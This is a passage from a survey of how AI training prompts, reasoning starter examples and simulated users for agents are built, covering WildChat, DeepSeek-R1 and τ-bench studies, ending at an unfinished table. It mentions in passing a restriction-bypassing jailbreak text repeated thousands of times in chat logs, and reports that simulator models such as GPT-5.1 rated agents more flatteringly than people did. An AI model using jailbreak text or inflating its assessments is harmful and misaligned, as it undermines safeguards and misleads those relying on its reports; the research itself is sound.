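The clearest difference is in how common toxic messages are. Nearly all of WildChat's are sexual. The invented datasets contain almost none, much like the prompts that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. ShareGPT's conversations are real, but they also contain very few, presumably because people don't publish their embarrassing ones.

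Invented prompts came closer to real ones in their mix of languages. English accounts for 56% of the messages in Open Assistant and 53% in WildChat, compared with 92% in ShareGPT. A project that recruits contributors in many countries can therefore at least roughly match the language mix of a real service.

Zhao and colleagues compared the datasets' diversity by training a copy of Llama 2 on the opening prompts of each one and measuring how well it predicted the prompts in the others. A model trained on a wider range of requests should predict new ones better. The WildChat model predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT prompts better than any model except the ones trained on those datasets, and it came close to the best result on Alpaca and Dolly. WildChat is also far larger than the invented datasets, which probably helped.

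Real logs also differ from one another. In *WildVis*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mapped prompts by similarity and found more creative writing in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat also had a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had clusters about chemistry. A free, anonymous service attracts some kinds of people more than others, and heavy users contribute more prompts to its logs than occasional ones. Some of the real prompts were also copies, including one text for getting around the chatbot's restrictions that appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users.

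Real prompts can be longer or shorter than invented ones. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web, and the prompts averaged 57 words. The expert-written questions in SimpleQA, a standard test for such models, averaged 16 words, and those in BrowseComp, a harder one, averaged 103. Real and invented prompts differed more consistently in purpose. Both tests consist of questions with a factual answer, but only 19.3% of the real prompts were simple factual lookups. The rest included requests for analysis, recommendations and guidance.

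### Why more synthetic questions did not help

A developer with no logs can have a model write test questions from the documents that users will ask about. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, checked how well this works for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's NotebookLM, with its default settings, wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. For comparison, 89 students listed 322 questions about their studies that they had recently needed answered.

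The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. A synthetic question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?". The topics also differed.

| Topic | Share of synthetic questions | Share of students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% |
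| Internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |

No single page answered 49% of the students' questions. Some required live data or personal details, and others were too vague. Every synthetic question had an answer because the model started from a page that contained one. SQuAD's crowd workers and VQA's sighted workers also wrote their questions with the source in front of them.

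Kucia and Gawlik measured the difference in topics with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

Here p and q are a topic's shares in the two sets, m is their average, and the sums run over all topics. The result is 0 bits if the shares are identical and 1 bit if the sets have no topic in common. For the two sets of questions it was 0.203 bits. Class schedules and the academic calendar each contribute about 0.038 bits, together more than a third of the total.

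The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions and compared each with the full set of 1,851. The average divergence was only 0.016 bits, so a small sample had nearly the same mix of topics as the full set, and it covered 93% of the full set's topics. Additional questions drew on more documents but hardly changed the mix. Sampling theory predicts this, since a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what the generator tends to produce. If the generator never produces questions about the academic calendar, generating ten times as many questions won't add any. Different instructions, such as a list of expected topics with a quota for each, might add them, but the study used only the default settings.

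The mismatch also affected the choice of how the chatbot searches for the right page, which it has to find before it can answer. The researchers tested three search methods. The percentages measure how often the right page was among the top five results. Only the 165 student questions with a known page could be included.

| Search method | Synthetic questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
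|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, first database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| By meaning, second database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keywords, second database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A developer who relied on the synthetic questions would choose the slowest method. On the students' questions, keywords did not help. The 1.8-point loss amounts to three questions, too few to show that keywords do harm. Returning the same five popular pages every time would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, matching the best search method.

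The students' questions came from a survey, so they are an imperfect substitute for usage logs. People may write less on a form than they would to a chatbot, so the difference in length is less certain than the difference in topics. The problem persists with newer generators. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a clear gap between real users and current models that play users in coding and writing tasks.

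### Models trained on real and invented prompts

Differences between prompts matter for training only if they change the resulting model. The most direct test of this is in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025), which compares real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M with Magpie, a leading set of invented prompts. To create Magpie, researchers gave a finished chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model filled in a request.

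In two of their comparisons, the same model answered both kinds of prompt, and both sets had the same number of examples. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on each set, and GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test with 80 conversations.

| Model that wrote the answers | Training examples | Score with real prompts | Score with invented prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
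| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Models trained on real prompts scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on MT-Bench, while scores varied by only about 0.1 when the same model retook the test. How the examples were selected may have contributed to the gap. To match Magpie's size, the team kept the real examples with the highest quality scores, which were the top 11% in the smaller comparison. Magpie's creators had used a similar filter, though perhaps a less strict one. MT-Bench and the real prompts also come from the same research group, so the test may suit those prompts.

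The team also trained three other base models on the full datasets. Two did better with real prompts, but OLMo 2 scored 6.49 with them and 6.85 with Magpie. With real prompts, it scored higher on the first question of each test conversation but much lower on the follow-up. That version of Magpie contained longer conversations, while the team had used only the opening prompt of each real conversation.

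The answers mattered more than the source of the prompts. Llama 3.1 scored 4.15 when Ma and colleagues trained it on the real prompts with the best of the original answers from 2023, and 6.82 when they replaced those answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 405B.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) combined real and invented material in *FineInstructions*. They turned about 18 million queries, mostly from real users, into templates with blanks, such as a request to compare one thing with another. A model filled the blanks with details from web documents and took the answers from the same documents. The researchers then pretrained separate 1.8-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of different text and tested them on MixEval, a set of questions from academic tests. The model trained on the template-based questions and answers scored 33.0%, compared with 27.1% for one trained on documents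 with ordinary synthetic questions added and 24.0% for one trained on the plain documents.

Realistic requests are only one possible reason for this. Patel and colleagues also removed poor answers with a judge model. Many of the competing questions, such as "What club does Helen like?", made no sense without their document. The researchers credit the whole method and did not test the real templates separately.

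In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) varied the description of the user instead of the request. They trained five models to personalize their answers, using profiles based either on posts from the social network Bluesky or on people a model had made up. The real profiles gave better results in 13 of 15 comparisons on recommending films, books and news. They did not help with music, which the posts seldom mentioned. The made-up profiles came from a deliberately simple method, so a more careful one might have narrowed the gap.

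These results favor real prompts for ordinary chat and recommendations, where many exist. They are weaker evidence about a cold start, because Magpie's prompts came from a model that had already learned what chat requests look like, an advantage missing when the behavior is new.

### What invented prompts can cover

Some real prompts are too private to use. Gurari and colleagues started with 48,169 questions that blind people had asked about photos and agreed to share. They removed 7,319, about 15%, mostly because the photo showed or might have shown something like a face, an address, a prescription or a bank statement. Blind people need help with prescriptions and mail, so the published questions provide little training data for some of the tasks that matter most to them. The researchers suggest creating such examples artificially, so that nobody has to share personal information.

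Other needs are rare. Only about four of the 322 student questions in Warsaw concerned thesis procedures, compared with more than 100 of the synthetic ones. Most students need those rules only once, but a wrong answer could cause serious problems. The synthetic questions also drew on 165 sources, while the students' questions drew on 53. Kucia and Gawlik therefore recommend using synthetic questions to check that a system can find everything in its collection, and 50 to 100 real ones to test how well it handles the way people ask.

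Logs can also lack evidence of a need because the existing product doesn't support it. The questions in Natural Questions, which came from Google's search logs, each stood alone because a search engine of that time treated each query separately. Wizard of Oz studies had already shown that people behave differently when they can have a conversation. In a 1983 study, someone asked for the largest computer disk under $40,000 and then wrote "The largest under $50 000?". In another, 36% of the questions depended on earlier ones. These staged conversations were a better guide for a developer planning a conversational assistant than millions of real searches.

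For developers who cannot afford enough realistic training data, De Vries and colleagues suggest training on invented examples and collecting a small realistic set for testing. Even a small set is hard to collect if nobody makes such requests yet. One solution is to have people do the work first, as in the app behind VizWiz, where people answered blind users' questions for years before a model could. A company could likewise have employees perform a new service by hand for a few hundred customers and record the customers' requests. This works for services that people can provide at a tolerable speed, but not for tasks such as coordinating dozens of software agents at once.

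## Starter examples for reasoning models, 2025 to 2026

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They check their intermediate results and abandon approaches that aren't working, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. Developers who wanted to train this behavior had plenty of prompts, because textbooks and competitions supply problems with known answers. But they lacked examples of the reasoning, so they mainly had to create answers rather than prompts. Chatbot users seldom ask to see wrong turns, and people who publish solutions usually leave them out. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent even there.

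RL could not easily fill the gap if a model rarely checked its own work. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known solution, had its model attempt each problem 16 times and scored attempt i as

A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Here r is the reward, and a higher A makes that attempt more likely in the future. If 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each success gets an A of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 attempts per problem, a habit that occurs in 1% of attempts will turn up at least once on about 15% of problems, while one that occurs in 0.01% of attempts will turn up on about one problem in 625. Even when the habit does turn up, it is reinforced only if that attempt succeeds. Starter examples,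 the training data for a first round of SFT, make the habit more common.

### How DeepSeek made its starter examples

DeepSeek first tried training without starter examples because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Each prompt began with the same instructions to think before answering and to mark the reasoning and the answer separately. The rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed this format.

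The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its work. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek noticed that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Pretraining had probably already taught the model to check its work occasionally, a habit that RL then strengthened.

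R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built starter examples for a second model, R1. The team had R1-Zero attempt thousands of reasoning problems several times each. They kept attempts that had the right answer and a readable format, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then converted more of it, using these rewrites as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, translated reasoning into the language of the question and turned R1-Zero's bare final answers into short written solutions.

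The starter examples thus contained R1-Zero's reasoning in a voice that DeepSeek's staff had chosen. They wanted the first person because users tend to find it more intuitive and engaging. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. The "we" may come from mathematical writing, where it is conventional. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no counts, but both models started from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from their later training. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the vivid reasoning to DeepSeek's engineering choices, not to human-like intelligence.

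### The route from the starter examples to R1

After SFT on the starter examples, DeepSeek ran a round of RL with an extra reward for staying in one language. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. After SFT on this larger set, DeepSeek ran a final round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows percentage scores on two mathematics competitions, AIME and a Chinese high school olympiad, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

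| Stage | AIME | Chinese olympiad | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the starter examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 after the first round of RL | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| R1 after SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

A few thousand examples raised the pretrained model's AIME score from about 16% to 59%. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, although the examples came from a model that had already been through a full RL run. The model still scored lower than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small starter set. R1 later caught up with R1-Zero on AIME but scored nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. The starter examples may be partly responsible for that gap, but so may the reward for using one language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowered performance.

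*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the SFT on 800,000 examples restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the finished R1 was never trained on top of the model that had learned from the starter examples. Any influence from those examples had to reach R1 through the 600,000 texts that the earlier model wrote after its first round of RL, much like the planted traits in the study by Roe and colleagues. DeepSeek also filtered these texts for readability and asked for a conversational tone in the new reasoning it produced for other tasks. R1's use of "I" could come from the starter set, these later choices, or both.

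Marjanović and colleagues also analyzed 400 of R1's chains of thought. R1 typically restates the problem, often ending with a phrase like "I need to find", and works out a first answer. It then reconsiders that answer one or more times, with openings such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and settles on a final one. This closely matches the starter examples DeepSeek wanted, which began by understanding the problem and went on to reflection and verification. Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's human-like habits may owe a lot to selected and edited data. They found a similar pattern in Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but a very different one in OpenAI's gpt-oss, so mathematical problems don't require R1's style of reasoning.

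ByteDance started with far fewer examples. According to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the company's experts used carefully worded prompts and conversations with an internal model to get answers with various reasoning patterns. "Tens" of good samples were enough to train a first reasoning model, which then produced many more solutions for an automatic checker to filter. The final SFT set had 400,000 examples. As in Self-Instruct, a very large dataset grew from a few people's choices, but ByteDance does not report whether different starting samples would have led to a different model.

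### Right habits with wrong answers

Gandhi and colleagues tested what starter examples need to contain. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same RL method for 250 steps. Both started poor at the game, but Qwen ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

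The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' reasoning:

- Verification means checking a result against the goal.
- Backtracking means dropping an approach that has failed.
- Subgoal setting means breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining means working from the target back to the given numbers.

Qwen showed all four behaviors before RL much more often than Llama did. To test whether this explained the gap, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions with chosen behaviors, then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of each type. After this fine-tuning, Llama improved during RL about as much as Qwen had.

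Llama did equally well when every starter example reached a wrong answer, as long as the reasoning showed the right behaviors. Starter examples with an empty chain of thought, or one filled with meaningless placeholders, left it at 30% to 35%, so the extra length was not what helped. Empty chains harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviors it already had. Starter examples can therefore remove useful behaviors as well as add them.

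The starter examples and the RL problems both came from Countdown, which might have made the preparation unusually effective. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, which another model had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama again matched Qwen when the text contained the four behaviors, but improved little without them. The final test was still Countdown, a game in which trying one combination after another works well.

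*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports the main finding for the same Llama model. When RL used few problems, or rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, it led to substantial gains only after SFT on written-out reasoning. SFT on answers with the reasoning removed did not help, even after the same additional pretraining.

### When self-correction does not help

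Starter examples help much less when a model already reasons in the desired way. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) tested several kinds of starter examples on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that works with text and images. Answers from the larger 7-billion-parameter version already contained phrases such as "re-check" before any RL. The scores below are averages over four tests of mathematics with images.

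| Starter examples | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 48.8 |
| Correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| Unchecked solutions | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| Wrong solutions only | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| A wrong solution, a "Wait" sentence, then a correct one | 47.4 | 48.7 |

Starter examples with wrong answers improved the model at first, as Gandhi and colleagues' result would suggest. After RL, though, the model scored slightly lower than one trained without starter examples. Correct starter examples still gave a two-point advantage after RL.

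In the last row, the researchers tried to teach self-correction with a template. They joined a wrong solution to a correct one with a fixed sentence about considering the problem from a different perspective. This also gave no advantage over RL alone.

In another experiment, they selected 10,000 correct solutions from the 32-billion-parameter model that contained an "aha moment", in which the model stops to re-evaluate its work. They compared these with 10,000 of the same model's correct solutions chosen at random. The model trained on the random solutions did better, even after RL. One possible reason is that a solution can contain the phrase "re-check" without any useful checking. The selection may also have favored confusing problems, since a model has more reason to reconsider when it is struggling. In Countdown, by contrast, most first attempts fail and backtracking is part of playing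 the game. Developers who choose starter examples by their wording may therefore teach a model to repeat the phrases without learning to check its work.

### Which formats RL keeps

Starter examples matter less if RL later removes their accidental features. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Echo Chamber* with small models they pretrained from scratch, so they knew all the pretraining data. The data included three sets of solved mathematics problems in recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 had solutions in two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 had solutions in ordinary language. They then applied RL using grade-school word problems and counted how often each format appeared in the models' answers.

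In nearly every run, one format quickly took over and the others almost disappeared. A model with 150 million parameters usually settled on TinyGSM's code, generally its most accurate format. But neither accuracy nor frequency reliably predicted which format would take over. In one run, 62% of the first answers were in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet TinyGSM's took over. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares stayed similar, but OpenMathInstruct1's less accurate format took over and the model ended up worse. A model with 1 billion parameters moved toward ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. Since the dominant format changed between these two sizes, the result is a poor guide to which format would dominate in a model the size of R1.

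RL also made small stylistic features more uniform. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used two kinds of quotation marks in the notes at the top of its code, and during RL it settled on one, though the choice does not affect whether the code works. A word like "I" could become fixed in the same way, but *Echo Chamber* did not test pronouns, and its formats came from pretraining rather than a separate starter set.

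The loss of formats depends partly on the training settings. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, preserved some answers in ordinary language, and final accuracy was about the same. Repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers caused only a mild shift toward one format, perhaps because each round restarted from the original model. DeepSeek's restart before SFT on 800,000 examples may have limited such a shift in R1, but those examples came from a model that had already gone through RL.

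### Selection by the RL problems

A model can still use more than one solution strategy after RL. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to do arithmetic with 11 numbers named by unfamiliar symbols. Half the problems gave a starting number and a series of operations and asked for the result. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. The starter set had 2,048 solved problems with two to five steps. Depending on the version, the solutions worked forward through the operations, backward from the end, or in a randomly chosen direction. Forward solutions suit problems that ask for the result, and backward solutions suit those that ask for the starting number.

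RL then used problems with six to nine steps. The table shows the accuracy on new problems of that length.

| Starter solutions | All problems, before RL | All problems, after RL | Find the result, after RL | Find the start, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

Models with one strategy never learned the other. Within about 40 training steps, the model with both strategies learned to use the one that suited each problem. When the researchers changed the RL mix so that 75% or 90% of the problems required finding the result, the share of forward solutions rose to match. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that a strategy becomes more frequent because it suits more of the RL problems, and suggest that the same process may explain the spread of backtracking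 in models like R1.

This explanation fits one of Gandhi and colleagues' results. When Llama's starter examples contained all four behaviors, RL strengthened backtracking and verification, which are useful in Countdown, and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But each of the latter two persisted when the starter examples combined it only with backtracking. So which behaviors RL removes depends partly on which others are in the starter data. Selection also can't fully explain the *Echo Chamber* run in which the less accurate format won.

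These results show that RL can correct the proportions in a starter set if the RL problems are well chosen. Omissions are more serious. Another test compared starter sets with and without problems made of two linked parts. RL on problems with three to five parts brought large gains after the first set and none after the second, even though the model could already solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that another team found RL could teach a model to combine skills, so this limit may not be general.

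RL doesn't always repair the damage from poor starter examples. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports that SFT on an existing reasoning dataset lowered Qwen2.5-VL's scores on three video understanding tests. After RL, the model given SFT first scored 61.7, 64.3 and 53.5, while one trained with RL alone scored 66.1, 71.2 and 56.4. The developers therefore left out the starter examples. They argue that modern pretrained models gain little from being shown a reasoning format, and that good reasoning examples are expensive to collect and often contain errors.

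Models may still need starter examples for formats that pretraining doesn't teach. *InftyThink+* (2026) describes a model that reasons in short segments and summarizes its progress after each one. Its developers made starter examples by cutting ordinary chains of thought into pieces and adding summaries. SFT taught the model only to imitate this format, so they used RL to teach it to use the format well.

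### The missing comparison of prompts

All these experiments concern how models answer, and most provide little evidence about the prompts. Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown problems throughout, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues changed the solutions but kept the same two kinds of problem. The three datasets in *Echo Chamber* drew on overlapping collections of school mathematics. Nearly all the tasks were mathematical, with answers that a program could check. In creative writing or advice, where the reward comes from a model's judgment, a style could persist because the judging model scores it highly, not because it leads to better answers.

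*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) warns that a biased set of starter prompts can make a model overfit to particular subjects and fail to learn broad patterns of reasoning. The developers therefore collected prompts from mathematics, programming, online shopping, dialogue and several languages.

About half of R1's 800,000 SFT examples were math and a quarter were code. Almost all had just one question and one answer, which DeepSeek says may limit the model in longer conversations. The RL questions were all in Chinese or English. When asked a question in another language, R1 sometimes reasons and answers in English, though DeepSeek suspects that pretraining is the cause.

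R1 also performs worse when a prompt includes worked examples, so DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem and the output they want. R1 may have had little practice with such prompts, because the mathematics problems in its RL data averaged 122 tokens, which leaves little room for worked examples. DeepSeek does not report testing this explanation.

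## Invented tasks and simulated users for agents, 2025 to 2026

The cold start is harder for AI agents than for reasoning models because developers lack both prompts and answers. Few people ask software to process a return or rebook a flight before it can do so. Even a real request is little use for training without the records, tools and rules needed to carry it out.

Agents are hard to train on live services because RL makes them attempt the same task many times, and an online store, for example, doesn't want to process thousands of trial refunds. Access keys, usage limits and frequent software changes add to the difficulty. Many developers therefore invent the whole situation, including the tools, records, task and user.

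### From a field of work to a task

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for every step of this process. A model divides each of 100 fields of work into subdomains, lists tasks in each subdomain, and invents tools for each task. In one example, the field is financial trading, the subdomain is options trading strategies, the task is working out the volatility implied by an option's price, and the tool is a calculator for option prices. Each tool has a description, a list of inputs and outputs, and error messages.

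A language model simulates these tools, which have no working program behind them. When an agent calls a tool, the model reads the tool's description and the current records and writes a suitable response, such as a message that a flight has no free seats. The researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found 94% correct. A second model stress-tested the tools and removed those that were hard to simulate reliably, which reduced the collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883.

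To create a task, a model picks several tools that could form a workflow. It writes a small task for the first tool, together with the correct tool call, and an agent attempts the task. If the agent succeeds, the system updates the records and moves on to the next tool. If not, the model writes a new small task. Finally, a model combines the small tasks into one request. This produced 79,925 tasks, each with a known solution.

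One of these tasks is to process the return of two items with defective screens, which takes eight tools. The request gives the order number, the return policy, the time of purchase to the second, the email template, the tax rate and the accounting code. It even includes the $649.48 refund that the agent is supposed to calculate. It also mentions that the customer wanted an exchange, though the agent has to issue a refund. A shop employee who needed help would probably write one line and expect the agent to look up the rest.

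### Adding a simulated user

The return task arrives in a single message, but many agents have to hold a conversation. *WRIT* (2026) describes a common way to create these conversations with a user simulator, a model that plays the user. The simulator receives a task and instructions on how to behave, while the agent receives the company's rules and a list of tools. They take turns until the agent completes or refuses the task. The record of all the messages, tool calls and tool results is called a trajectory. The developers keep only correct and complete trajectories and use them for SFT.

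Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, deliberately leave details out of the user's request. In one of their 15,096 tasks, the simulated user asks the agent to fix a checkout service that is returning errors again. The user also knows that a new version has just gone live and that the service ran out of memory, but reveals this only if the agent asks.

Their reason has more to do with RL than with realism. If a request spells out every step, all attempts earn similar rewards, which gives RL little to work with. They score each attempt as

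R = F × (G + Q) / 2

where G is the share of the task's subgoals that the agent reached and Q is the share of the necessary questions that it asked. F is 0 if the agent did something forbidden, such as restarting a system during a database repair, and 1 otherwise. An agent that reaches three of four subgoals and asks one of two questions scores 0.625. The method teaches agents to ask for missing information, but it also gives them a user who has the decisive facts and shares them on request. Real users may not know why their service is failing.

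### How DeepSeek started reasoning with tools

Agents also need examples of how to work. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but it wanted a model that could use tools while it reasoned. It got the first examples by prompting alone, with a new system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request). In the published version, DeepSeek tells the model to run Python code during its reasoning, to start early, and to run code at most 20 times. The results were unreliable, but the model occasionally did what DeepSeek wanted, and RL could then reinforce those attempts.

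The wording of such instructions could affect the finished model, because they also express the staff's preferences, such as keeping the reasoning succinct. That preference apparently did not last, since DeepSeek found that the finished model often checked its work redundantly and produced very long trajectories. However, the company saw this on other kinds of tasks and did not report comparing different instructions.

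For RL, DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 tasks.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Tools and data | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Invented | Written by models |

Models wrote 64% of these prompts, and none came from actual user interactions. DeepSeek also added some examples from its older training data to the search tasks, to better reflect real use.

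For the general tasks, an agent gathered data, built tools, and wrote each task along with one program that solves it and another that checks solutions. It then gradually made the task harder. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, both restaurants that day must have a rating of at least 4.0 and together cost less than 350 yuan, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Different limits apply to cheaper hotels. A program can easily check such a plan, but a real traveler is more likely to make a vague request, such as for somewhere nice that isn't too expensive.

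### The assumptions in each step

These methods make training practical by simplifying the work, and each simplification contains an assumption about users or their tasks.

| Part of the task | What developers typically do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Keep those that a model can imitate reliably | Software behaves as its description promises |
| Goal | Keep tasks that a model has solved | The agent can do what the user asks |
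| Details | Put them in the request or give them to the simulated user | The user knows what they want and has the facts |
| Conversation | Have a model play the user | People respond much as the model does |
| Check | Compare the outcome with a fixed solution or set of rules | A program can recognize what the user would call success |

Training could turn these assumptions into habits. For example, an agent that never meets an impossible task gets no practice in recognizing one. Models trained on sighted people's questions about images similarly struggled to recognize when blind users' photos did not contain the answer. Researchers have tested the assumptions about conversations and checks most directly, by replacing simulated users with people.

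### Simulated customers compared with people

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer service agents in which a model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced that model with 451 people. The participants worked on 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people for each task. The researchers then gave the same tasks to 31 user simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so any differences came from the users.

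GPT-4o, one of the simulators, wrote very differently from the participants. The table shows the share of each user's messages with a given feature.

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

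In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and for the order number if the customer had it. A participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered every part in full sentences and explained that it couldn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to finish and GPT-4o took three. In another task, the agent found the wrong flight reservation. The participant kept repeating that it was wrong, but GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation.

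For each feature, the researchers compared a simulator's average M with the human average H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness scored about 48. An index from 0 to 100 combines scores like this with measures of task success and feedback. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while different groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer. For example, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5.

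The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. It did worse with four models that other teams had trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to those models' difficulty following complicated role instructions, not to greater realism.

Simulators also gave more flattering feedback. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

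τ-bench's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, often disagreed with the participants too. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. They considered it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed, although some of these were probably correct refusals. Other researchers have found faults in this version of τ-bench's tasks and scoring. The success rates presumably come from the same check, so the difference between people and simulators is more informative than either rate alone.

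The participants were also playing a role. They were paid online workers in the United States, mostly native English speakers, and each had instructions describing a customer's goal. Some of their messages may have been short because they wanted to finish quickly. A customer who has actually lost a suitcase might write more, or get angry sooner.

Asking the simulator to act more like a person did not close the gap. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages with polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the participants' 11%. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the participants' 6%. The share of its messages containing a dash also rose, from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for participants. The simulator's overall index fell from 70.9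 to 64.6.

### Why a good assistant may be a poor user

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* compares whole distributions of behavior, because a simulator could match people's average behavior and still miss most of their variety. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted each user's goal, and asked 24 simulators to pursue the same goals with a fixed assistant. A model then described how each user had behaved, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how differently real and simulated users were spread across these clusters, where a lower value means a closer match.

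| Users compared with the WildChat sample | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
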